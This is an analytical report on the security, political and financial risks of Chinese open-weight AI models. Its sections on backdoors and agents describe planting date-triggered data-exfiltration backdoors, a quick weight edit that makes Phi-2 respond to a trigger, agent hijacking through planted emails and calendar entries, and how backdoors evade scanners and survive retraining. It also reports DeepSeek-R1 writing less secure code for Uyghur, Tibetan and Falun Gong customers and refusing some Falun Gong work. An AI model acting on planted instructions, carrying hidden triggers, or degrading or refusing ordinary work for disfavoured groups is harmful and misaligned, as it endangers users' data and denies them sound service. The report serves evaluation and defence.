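| Dependence | The developer stops publishing new versions | For the version it has, yes. For the next one, no |

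### Where the data goes

Prompts typed into DeepSeek's own service go to China, but the weights can run elsewhere. According to Memorandum's *China Is Winning The AI War Washington Cannot See*, Amazon and Microsoft both offer Chinese open-weight models on their clouds. An American company can therefore use these models and keep its data in Ohio or Virginia. It has to trust Amazon or Microsoft with that data, but it probably trusts them with other data already.

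Running the weights on one's own hardware does not fully protect data if the model works as an agent, with tools that can send an email or open a web page. *SilentCall* (2026) describes training an open-weight agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy included a particular date and an extra command that sent data out. An agent with a flaw like this could leak a bank's records even if the bank ran it on its own premises.

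The bank can greatly reduce this danger by letting the agent connect only to approved addresses. That precaution is worth taking with an American model too, because an outsider can misdirect even an agent built on a trustworthy model. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a calendar entry, and the agent follows them. CAISI calls this agent hijacking.

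### What a backdoor in the weights would be

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only after a certain trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares it to an instruction to do something if a certain phrase appears. In ordinary software, a reviewer could look for the line of code containing that instruction, but a model has no such line, only billions of numbers that all contribute to every answer.

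Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a million billion possible three-token phrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 30 years.

Planting a simple backdoor is much easier. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, made Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, print a short marker in response to a trigger. The procedure took 332 seconds and changed roughly 5,600 of the model's 2.78 billion parameters (about 0.0002%). On eight ordinary test prompts, the altered model's top choice for the next token always matched the original's. Printing a marker is harmless, and eight prompts are a small check, but the experiment suggests that a buyer could easily miss such a change in normal testing.

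### How well researchers can find one

Microsoft's scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples used to poison them. It extracts memorised text, looks for recurring phrases, and ranks them by their effect on the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It did less well on six models whose hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, where the output varies, and reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them.

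Other methods look promising on small models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors without running the models, though the method became less reliable when the attacker had prepared for it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes finding phrases close to a known trigger without setting off the backdoor.

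Showing that a model is clean is harder. Tanveer's own scanner labelled four of five poisoned models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". A bank that rejected every suspicious model would therefore have rejected all the clean ones. Microsoft's scanner was tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 200 times that number.

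Retraining a model does not guarantee that it is safe either. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which hidden behaviour survived further training, and others in which specially built backdoors passed from one model to another through distillation.

### Whether anyone has found one in a Chinese model

Nobody has publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to Viola Zhou's reporting for Rest of World, as summarised in Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* reports that the security company HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1 in detail and found no evidence of a country-specific backdoor.

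The absence of a reported backdoor in R1 is moderately reassuring, because its weights have been public since January 2025 and many security researchers would like to be the first to find one. But backdoor scanners are still immature, so a carefully made backdoor could have escaped notice.

Publishing the weights is also a poor way to attack a particular customer, because it would leave the evidence in a file that thousands of outsiders have copies of and can examine again whenever detection improves. With a closed model, the developer could give one ministry bad answers for an afternoon and then stop, leaving no file to inspect. A customer who fears sabotage by a Chinese developer should therefore prefer its open-weight models to its closed ones.

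A criminal unconnected to the developer could also download a Qwen model, plant a backdoor and upload the result under a similar name. Users can guard against this by comparing the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with one from the developer. Tanveer points out that a matching checksum shows only that the file is the expected one, not that it is harmless. The same trick works with Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, so tampered copies are not a distinctly Chinese danger, though a flaw planted on Beijing's orders would be.

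### DeepSeek's security and political slant in 2025

In September 2025 CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. In CAISI's simulated offices, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The jailbreak result that Fedasiuk cites, 94% against 8%, comes from the same evaluation.

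CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. The rates were low, averaging 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for the DeepSeek models and 2% to 3% for the American models, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. A parcel company's chatbot would rarely touch these subjects, though a school or newspaper might deal with them every day.

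The Commerce Department presented the results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous", but tests of one company's models can't support such a broad claim. In July 2026, CAISI later tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on Zhipu's GLM-5.2, using emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). GLM-5.2 also resisted attacks designed specifically for it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as closed American models. Poor resistance to hijacking was evidently a weakness of DeepSeek's 2025 models, not of Chinese models in general. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers ability and cost but not hijacking, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek has caught up.

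Political slant has lasted longer, and it depends heavily on the language of the question. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI used a larger set of questions for Kimi than for DeepSeek, so the two models' scores aren't comparable.

Running the model locally does not remove its slant, but having the weights makes it possible to train the slant out. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) describes a DeepSeek model that generated a response stating there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A second model, distilled from the first, generated a response stating that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

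### Whether politics makes the code worse

Political slant in a model's writing is easier to notice than a security flaw in its code. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether politically sensitive words made DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not affect the results.

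They gave R1 50 coding tasks and varied only the description of the customer, for example "a financial institution based in Taiwan". R1 answered each task five times for each of 121 descriptions, producing 30,250 programs. Another language model graded the programs for security. Its grades matched a human expert's on 91% of a sample of 85.

When R1 was given no description of the customer, 19% of its programs had serious flaws, close to the 16% that Lawfare gives for a Western open model. For an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%, or about 68 flawed programs out of 250 instead of about 48. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%.

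With 120 variations to compare, one or two gaps of that size could arise by chance. But the bad results clustered around the Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, which is better evidence. In a follow-up, the web application R1 built for a Uyghur group didn't check whether users had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. The website R1 built for a football fan club had milder flaws.

R1 also refused to write code for the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases. Sometimes it worked out a detailed plan before refusing. Since the researchers used no outside filter, the refusals must come from the weights.

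CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training R1 to speak badly of certain groups may have unintentionally made it work badly for them. The cause matters to anyone deciding whether DeepSeek is hostile or careless, though it makes no difference to the Uyghur group's members.

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz tried to replicate the study using two of the sensitive descriptions and a neutral one on 20 tasks, five times each, and saw no noticeable difference. A second test with 282 prompts and a more mechanical way of finding flaws gave the same result. These tests were small enough to miss a rise of eight percentage points. In the first one, the grader judged about 85% of the code insecure even without sensitive words,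 which left little room for that share to rise. CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method, so the two teams may have measured different things. The effect in R1 is plausible but not firmly established.

### The same question about newer models

The nearest thing to a repeat on newer models comes from Booz Allen, an American defence contractor. In May 2026 it tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and compared the code they wrote for an unspecified user with the code they wrote for a US government agency. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) gives these changes in its vulnerability score:

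| Model | Change when the user is a US agency |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | No change |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

The four Chinese models differ from each other more than most of them differ from Claude. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, including Claude, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, so a rule against Chinese models would have excluded the best performer.

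The test behind the 130% figure was too small. Booz Allen made 3,389 runs but could score only 1,016 of them because the models refused so often. That left about 200 per model, spread over several tasks and 27 descriptions of the user. In the technical appendix, Booz Allen also writes that the Chinese models always refused to help American agencies with tasks directed at China, but a chart in the same appendix shows one of them refusing only 8% of the time.

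Two outside researchers commented on the study in Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London thought the prompts were unnatural, since few officials tell a chatbot that they work for the FBI, and said the evidence didn't justify conclusions about Chinese models as a class. Lennart Heim, formerly of RAND, found the study credible but thought deliberate sabotage was "pretty implausible" and the difference was probably small in practice. He added that AI agents learn who a user works for without being told, for instance from a licence notice naming the agency at the top of a file.

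Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose, and that it saw no backdoors. It still recommends banning these models from government and critical infrastructure, and it sells the kind of testing that would be used to decide which models to trust. A representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online, so its results, unlike CrowdStrike's, could partly reflect something the hosting service added. A company running the weights itself would avoid any such addition.

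Whichever study is right, software companies have reason to review all AI-written code before using it. Even without any political words, about a fifth of R1's programs had serious flaws, and the Western model was only slightly better. Review will catch many flaws, whether or not political words triggered them.

### Depending on the next release

In March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model. It was partly funded by Geniac, a government programme to develop Japanese AI. Homeland Security Newswire reports that people who inspected the model's configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. The laboratory Abeja also received Geniac funding for a model, which is built on Alibaba's Qwen, as is Singapore's Sea-Lion.

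American companies rely on Chinese models too. Fox News reports that Meta and Perplexity use them, as well as Airbnb. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated about an 80% chance that a start-up was using a Chinese model. Memorandum explains that he meant start-ups already building on open weights, a much smaller group than all start-ups.

Nobody in Beijing can switch off Rakuten AI 3.0 or Sea-Lion the way Washington temporarily switched off two of Anthropic's closed models in June. But Beijing or the developers can withhold the next version. Webster notes that the Chinese government could stop a release, and Alibaba has already chosen to keep Qwen4-Max closed.

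If the supply stopped, Sea-Lion's developers could keep the current model while they moved to another base, such as Amazon's Ergo. They would have to repeat their own training on it, which is much easier if they have kept their data and tests. Sea-Lion would also become somewhat less capable, since Ergo trails the best Chinese open-weight models. That would inconvenience a translation service, but it would be more serious for a government that had let its own AI expertise decline because the free models were so good.

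Dependence is therefore a real but slow-moving risk, and open weights reduce it. The risk specific to Chinese models is that Beijing might use the supply of new ones as leverage. Japan and Singapore would still depend on a foreign supplier if they built on Llama instead, and Washington has also shown that it will restrict models.

### What a model's nationality reveals

Rakuten AI 3.0 is labeled as Japanese, but its weights are largely Chinese. Chang and colleagues, who work for the network equipment maker Cisco and the AI company VAIL, argue that such mixtures make the publisher's country a poor guide to what a model contains. Their main example is Nvidia's Nemotron family. Of the 46 Nemotron models they examined with VAIL's method, Nvidia had built 27 on Qwen weights, nine on Meta's Llama weights and ten on its own weights.

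The researchers then tested whether the ancestry was still detectable after Nvidia's retraining. VAIL's method gives every model the same input and compares the patterns in their responses. For each Nemotron model, the researchers identified the 100 most similar models in a catalogue of 1,159. Qwen models made up 14.9% of the catalogue, but 28.1% of the closest matches for Nemotrons built on Qwen and 3.9% for those built on Llama. By Cisco's method, which compares the weights themselves, the Nemotrons built on Qwen were also more similar to Qwen models than those built on Llama were.

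Chang and colleagues acknowledge that similarity doesn't prove descent, because models trained on the same text can also resemble each other. Even if a Nemotron model is descended from another model, it hasn't necessarily inherited any flaws. Cisco sells security products and would benefit if customers decided that every model's ancestry needed checking, but the basic facts about Nemotron come from Nvidia's own documentation.

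Distillation can also pass a model's traits to another model that doesn't share its weights. CrowdStrike found that the 70-billion-parameter R1, which is built on the American model Llama, often showed the political effect on code more strongly than the full R1. In Albergotti's example, however, the distilled model lost the censorship. A buyer has to test the particular model to find out whether it has kept such traits.

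A bank that bans models from Chinese publishers would reject a Qwen model running on an isolated server with no connection to Alibaba, but accept an Nvidia Nemotron model built on the same weights. To protect its data, the bank should check who runs the server, and it should check for insecure code by testing what the model writes. A model's origin matters most for hidden behaviour, because Beijing could pressure Alibaba in a way it could not pressure Nvidia. But a backdoor planted in Qwen might also survive in models that others build on it, so the bank would need to know what a model was built on as well as who published it.

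## Whether new Chinese models destabilise financial markets

People who never use a Chinese model can still lose money when one comes out. US share prices fell after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and again after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Some of the models' critics call such releases economic weapons. Neither release destabilised the financial system, but between January 2025 and July 2026 investors and technology companies borrowed far more money to invest in AI, so another fall of the same size could do more damage.

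### When a fall in prices becomes instability

A stable financial system "absorbs rather than amplifies shocks", according to the Bank of England's April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus*. Share prices can fall a long way without testing the system's ability to do this. If a teacher's pension pot holds $100,000 of shares and the shares lose 10% of their value, the teacher is $10,000 poorer, but nobody has to sell anything.

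A fall in share prices can do more damage when investors have borrowed to buy the shares, because they may have to sell them to repay the bank. Those sales push prices down further and get other borrowers into trouble. Lenders who can't tell which borrowers are at risk may stop lending to all of them, including a sound bakery that needs an overdraft to pay its staff. Companies that can't renew their loans then default, and their lenders lose money too.

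Signs of instability after a model release would be forced selling, frozen lending and defaults. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) applies a stricter standard, calling a risk systemic when it impairs important lending and does severe economic harm, according to Bentzien (2026) in *IWF sieht drei Hauptrisiken für Finanzstabilität*.

### Two sell-offs of the same size

Taboga measured how prices moved around each release. The S&P 500 covers 500 large US companies, and the Nasdaq 100 leans towards technology.

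| | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | Not listed | −35.1% |

The two American indices fell almost equally, but different companies bore the losses. Taboga attributes this to investors learning different things from the releases. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and DeepSeek said it had spent very little on training. Investors concluded that AI would need less computing than they had thought, and sold shares in the companies that supply it.

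K3 was not cheap in the same way. Its price of $15 per million output tokens was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used more tokens than most models. The full set of tests from Artificial Analysis, a testing company, cost $2,437 to run with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $712 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2. K3 was also the slowest of the six models Taboga compared. In his reading, investors learned from K3 that the market had gained one more supplier at roughly the existing price.

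The new supplier most threatened companies that sold similar products and little else. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 overtook it, and Zhipu lost more than a third of its market value. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models, but their share prices hardly moved. Taboga attributes this to their cloud services, customers and distribution, which let them profit from AI whoever makes the best model. A simpler possible explanation is that models bring in only a small part of a conglomerate's income, so even a disaster in that business would barely affect its share price.

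K3 hurt two Chinese developers most in percentage terms, so the pattern of losses doesn't look like a well-aimed attack on American companies. American companies lost more in dollars because they are much larger.

Taboga warns against treating any of these numbers as the effect of a release. Both falls came while companies were reporting their earnings. In July, investors were already reassessing chip shares, and fighting between the United States and Iran had resumed. Towfighi and Isidore report in *Nasdaq sinks 2%, Asian stocks drop on concerns over Chinese AI advances* that oil rose above $85 a barrel, reviving fears of inflation. They also report that Alphabet fell 4% on the Thursday, after news that it was delaying an important AI model. News of the delay could account for most of Alphabet's loss in the table.

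The true effect of K3 could be smaller than the recorded fall, or larger if good news elsewhere held prices up. The January window also covers one day of trading, from a Friday's close to the following Monday's, while the July window covers two.

Press totals for the July losses are harder still to interpret. According to a TechTimes headline that Taboga cites, K3 wiped $3.3 trillion off chip stocks. In ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026), Tony Sycamore of the broker IG gives a loss of $314 billion, but he is referring to a fall in the estimated values of OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which had listed shares at the time. The $3.3 trillion can't be the loss for the two days in the table. The world index of chip shares that Taboga uses fell 6.7%, so a loss that large would mean chip companies had been worth about $49 trillion, which is implausible.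 The headline probably counts earlier losses as well.

Reports also disagreed about where prices fell. CNN's first account listed South Korea among the falling markets, but the South Korean market was closed that Friday for a national holiday. The later version by Towfighi and Isidore corrects this and reports falls of more than 6% in Taiwan and 4% in Japan.

### What DeepSeek's training cost

The January 2025 sell-off depended heavily on one figure in a DeepSeek technical report dated 27 December 2024. The report put the cost of training V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, at $5.576 million. A second figure, $294,000, appeared in September 2025, too late to have affected share prices in January. It is not the full cost of R1, because it covers only a late stage of training, in which the model learned by trial and error to solve problems, and excludes the cost of training V3.

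The two figures add up to about $5.9 million, but developing R1 cost more than that. According to Taboga, the larger figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one part of a design to see what it contributes. Both figures cover only computing, so they also leave out salaries.

Even so, accounting explains only part of the gap with American models. Stanford's AI Index estimated the computing cost of training GPT-4 at $79 million and of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at $170 million. Like DeepSeek's total, these estimates cover computing, and the lower one is more than 13 times as large. The main weakness of DeepSeek's figures is that they come mostly from DeepSeek itself, and later analysts have questioned them.

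US export controls made the low figure more alarming to investors. They believed that DeepSeek could not buy the best chips, so it must have found a way to manage without them. They reasoned that Google and Microsoft could copy the method and would then need fewer chips than analysts had forecast, so Nvidia was worth less.

Cheaper training does not necessarily reduce demand for chips. A company that can train a model for a tenth of the cost can buy a tenth as many chips, or buy the same number and train a much bigger model. Cheaper AI also attracts more users, whose requests also need chips.

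Later evidence that DeepSeek and Moonshot used Blackwell chips affects this reasoning mainly for K3. The weights of DeepSeek-V3 match the older Hopper generation, so the evidence has no bearing on DeepSeek's cost figure. When K3 came out, nobody outside Moonshot knew which chips the company had used, and ChinaTechNews presented the launch as a challenge to the view that export controls would hold China back. If Moonshot trained K3 on Blackwell chips, K3 is a poor example of doing without them. A laboratory's willingness to take legal risks or rent chips abroad to get Nvidia's newest products is, if anything, evidence of demand for them.

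Investors who sold Nvidia shares because K3 seemed to reduce the need for its best chips were therefore probably mistaken. Others sold because they expected more competition to leave American laboratories with less money for chips, and the Blackwell evidence doesn't affect that argument.

### What happened after each release

US shares quickly recovered from the DeepSeek sell-off, and technology companies kept building data centres. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Taboga. In November 2026 the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*.

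Taboga sees this as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource once they learn to use it efficiently. The prediction that cheap training would shrink demand for chips was wrong, although Nvidia might have grown even faster without R1.

Chip shares fell for most of July, the month K3 was released, although the S&P 500 was still only about 2% below its record on 17 July. *Nelinkertainen vipu kaatoi hetkessä tähtisijoittajan tekoälyrahaston* (2026), from the Finnish investment site Salkunrakentaja, puts the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index's total fall from its 22 June peak at 28.6%. Less than a fifth of that fall came in the two days around K3's release, and the slide had begun more than three weeks before anyone outside Moonshot could have tried the model.

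The scare about K3's ability itself did not last long. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on Artificial Analysis's index.

### How falling shares can force a sale

Nine technology companies make up almost 40% of the S&P 500's value, according to *The market's big AI doubts are exposing the riskiest players* (Morrow and Towfighi, 2026). The chipmakers SK Hynix and Samsung make up half of South Korea's main index. A saver who buys an S&P 500 fund to spread risk therefore puts almost $40 of every $100 into nine companies whose prices depend largely on AI. This concentration means that a sharp fall in AI shares would affect most savers, but it doesn't force any of them to sell.

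Borrowing can destabilise financial markets by forcing investors to sell as prices fall. Suppose a hedge fund has $10 million of its investors' money, borrows $30 million more and buys $40 million of shares. If the shares fall 10%, they are worth $36 million, and after subtracting the debt the fund has only $6 million of its own. To return to its original ratio of debt to its own money, it must sell $12 million of shares in a falling market, leaving it with $24 million of shares. A 25% fall would wipe out the investors' money. A lender's demand for more collateral after such losses is called a margin call.

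In July 2026 this happened to Situational Awareness, a San Francisco hedge fund founded by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Salkunrakentaja reports that the fund's listed holdings were about four times its investors' money, as in the example, and that its largest ones fell by 35% to 47% that month. Its bets against software companies such as Adobe, intended as a hedge, also lost money. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America demanded collateral that the fund did not have.

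On 30 July the fund sold its portfolio of listed shares to a larger rival, Citadel, after two other firms had looked at it and declined. Citadel paid 10% less than the market price, and the deal calmed fears of wider selling and reversed some of the month's losses, according to Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Take Big Hit in July After Bruising AI Selloff*. Without a single buyer, the fund would have had to sell in the open market, where other traders could have anticipated its sales and sold first.

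K3 was at most one cause of the fund's collapse. Salkunrakentaja blames growing doubts about whether AI companies could afford their debts, and SK Hynix's US share listing on 10 July, which led investors to unwind leveraged bets in Korea. Finance News Network notes that K3 arrived as chip shares were falling faster and small investors in South Korea were facing margin calls. K3 may well have made things worse for people already close to their limits, but nobody has measured by how much.

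Many others have borrowed in the same way. Since 2024, hedge funds' equity positions and the borrowing behind them have grown from 10% to about 15% of advanced economies' GDP, according to IMF figures in Realtid's *IMF: Belånad AI-boom hotar världens marknader*. Small investors have used leveraged funds, which borrow to multiply a share's daily gains and losses. South Korea restricted some of these funds in July, after its stock exchange halted trading nine times in a year because of sharp price moves.

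### How a cheap model could affect lenders

Technology companies used to pay for data centres mostly out of their profits. Now most of the largest operators, known as hyperscalers, spend more than they earn and borrow the difference. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, which Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) puts at about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The IMF's figure is 10%, up from less than 1% in 2024.

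Besides issuing bonds, hyperscalers have made commitments of more than $4 trillion that don't appear as debt on their balance sheets, according to a European Central Bank (ECB) estimate reported in Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. Some of their debts will also outlast the chips they paid for, so a lender may still be waiting for repayment in 2036 on equipment that nobody wants to rent after 2031.

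Much of the money also circulates among the same companies. For example, a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which promises to spend $15 billion on the cloud company's servers. The cloud company counts the promise as future revenue and borrows to build the servers. If a cheap rival takes many of the laboratory's customers, the laboratory may be able to pay for only half of what it promised. The cloud company then loses money on its investment and on its sales but still owes the full debt.

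*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion of investment and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue.

Chinese open-weight models could strain this arrangement by making it harder for American laboratories to charge enough to keep their promises. The ECB comes closest to saying this. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports the bank's November warning that share prices rest on "ambitious earnings expectations" that cheaper AI models could upset, and that losses could spread from shares to bonds.

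A cheap model still has to run on someone's servers, though. If customers leave Anthropic for a company that hosts K3, the data centre's owner may just get a different tenant, so Taboga expects open models to move profits around the AI industry more than destroy them. Lenders to a data centre that anyone can rent are therefore safer than lenders to a laboratory that sells only its model. The data centre's lenders would be in serious trouble if AI as a whole earned too little to pay for the servers, which could happen without any Chinese competition.

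Some lenders have become more careful, though they are still far from refusing to lend. At the end of July, the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied roughly a 50% chance that the company, which rents out AI servers, would default within five years. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports the Bank of England's finding that, by November, some private credit funds, which lend to companies in place of banks, were choosing their data-centre deals more selectively.

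Banks seem fairly well protected from direct losses. By June, euro area banks had committed €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain, according to UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area*. This is a small sum for the euro area's banking system, and the companies had not yet drawn €11 billion of it. In the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), Vice-President Boris Vujčić writes that banks could still suffer through their strong links with investment funds and other non-banks. For example, a bank that has never lent to a data centre may have lent to a hedge fund that owns the data centre's bonds.

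### The official verdict so far

Officials have become more worried as the debt has grown. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said that companies were paying for the AI boom mostly with their own money, so a fall in share prices would not necessarily spread to the rest of the financial system. In January 2026 *Financing the AI boom* (2026), written by economists for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, still said the risks to stability appeared moderate. By July the Bank of England was warning that a sharp fall in AI shares could cut British GDP by as much as 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026).

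In October the IMF noted "growing evidence" that AI may need less investment than companies are making, which is close to what investors feared after R1. The IMF wrote that an AI sell-off does not necessarily threaten stability by itself, but could become systemic if weaknesses elsewhere amplified it. It also tested how banks would cope with an AI slowdown combined with trouble in bond markets. Most coped, but banks with 22% of the world's banking assets ended up with weak capital, compared with 18% in the previous year's test, according to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

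The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, is the best official account of the effects of the recent sell-offs. It describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one market more likely to reach another. But it finds that, despite some amplification within markets, "spillovers across markets have been limited". Major share indices had fallen by 4% to 6% over the previous three months, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, and Britain's financial system had coped.

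Judged by the three signs of instability, R1 produced little beyond a large fall in prices. K3 contributed to the July sell-off, in which at least one large fund and many small investors were forced to sell and lenders showed some caution. No freeze in lending or wave of defaults followed.

That record is less reassuring about the next release than it seems. Hyperscalers had issued few bonds when R1 arrived but many by the time K3 did. Ordinary savers are also more directly exposed than they were in July, because Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November. The ECB warns that large listings can pass "unquantified risk" to buyers who know less than the sellers. If a rival releases a cheaper model of similar quality next year, those buyers will see the effect on Anthropic's share price the same day.

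### Whether a cheap American model would do the same

A free American model as good as K3 would probably disrupt markets in much the same way. The day after K3 was announced, investors in Tokyo and Taipei doubted whether spending on AI would ever pay off, Mark Malek of Siebert Financial told ChinaTechNews. He thought any laboratory that gave away a leading model would have that effect, whatever its country.

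The American model might do more damage to established laboratories. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, called the fall in Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft shares after K3 "misplaced", because he doesn't expect American companies or government agencies to adopt Chinese models to save money. Some companies already have. But many banks and government contractors do avoid Chinese models, and they could readily switch to an American one.

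The models' Chinese origin mattered more to how much they surprised investors. Many had assumed that export controls would keep Chinese laboratories well behind, and R1 and K3 challenged that assumption in a way an American release would not have. This kind of surprise fades with repetition. Origin also affects who gains. If Amazon released the cheap model, its shareholders might gain some of what others lost, whereas few investors in the S&P 500 own a stake in Moonshot.

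Publishing a model's weights adds to the pressure on prices, because other companies can then sell the same model cheaply. But markets fell in July, ten days before Moonshot published K3's weights. Investors knew the weights were coming, so the fall doesn't show how they would have reacted to a closed K3. Taboga thinks the important news was the arrival of another supplier, so he would presumably expect a closed model at the same price to have much of the same effect.

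Restricted chips mattered mainly through investors' belief that Chinese laboratories were managing without them.

### Cyberattacks on the financial system

A model can also threaten financial stability by helping someone carry out a cyberattack on a bank. This risk does not depend on AI companies' profits or share prices. According to the summary of the Bank of England's November report, the growing abilities of open-weight models and AI agents are making cyber risks "a more prominent threat to financial stability".

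An attack threatens the whole financial system when it stops something that everyone relies on. If criminals disable the system that transfers money between banks on payday, employers can't pay staff, tenants miss their rent, and people may rush to withdraw cash from banks that nobody has attacked. Copying a bank's customer list harms the customers, and the bank may pay a fine, but salaries still arrive. Vamvakidis and Wu also worry about attacks on a cloud provider or widely used software, because many institutions depend on the same few suppliers.

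The October thefts from South Korean banks, in which the attacker used DeepSeek, harmed tens of thousands of customers but did not stop payments or set off a run on the banks. No public evidence links a Chinese open-weight model to a disruption of the wider financial system.

Defenders have less time than they used to. According to Vamvakidis and Wu, in more than 70% of reported cases in 2026, attackers exploited a software flaw before its maker had a real chance to fix it, more than double the share in 2021. The figure covers all attacks, with or without AI, so it can't show what any model contributed. In July the Bank of England was still unsure whether better AI would help attackers or defenders more. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that the Bank expected banks to have to update their software more often either way, and that each update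 carries a small risk of breaking something.

Open weights matter more in this channel than in the stock market, because nobody can recall a model that an attacker has downloaded, though the developer's nationality matters less. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, said that "AI does not stop at the borders" and wants countries, including China in particular, to test new models together before and after release (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

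Both channels could also operate at once. During a sell-off like July's, funds have to move collateral to their lenders within hours. If an attack stopped those payments, a fund that had the money could still miss its margin call, and its lenders might sell its shares.

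## What restrictions on the models could achieve

In early December 2026, American businesses could still download and use Chinese open-weight models. The White House had considered a ban in July and dropped it for the time being, while Beijing was drafting its own export controls. Most of these restrictions would bind ordinary businesses, which generally obey the law, but would have little effect on the PLA, which can get Chinese models at home. They could hinder criminal hackers who depend on commercial services, but would do less to stop those who need only a copy of the model.

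| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it stop the PLA? | Criminal hackers? | Ordinary businesses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on using or hosting the models | Dropped for now | No | Hardly | Yes, in the United States |
| Sanctions or a trade blacklist for Moonshot | Threatened in July, no known action | No | No | Those that need a contract with Moonshot |
| Limits on government use | Some in force, wider ones pending | No | No | Government suppliers, under the wider ones |
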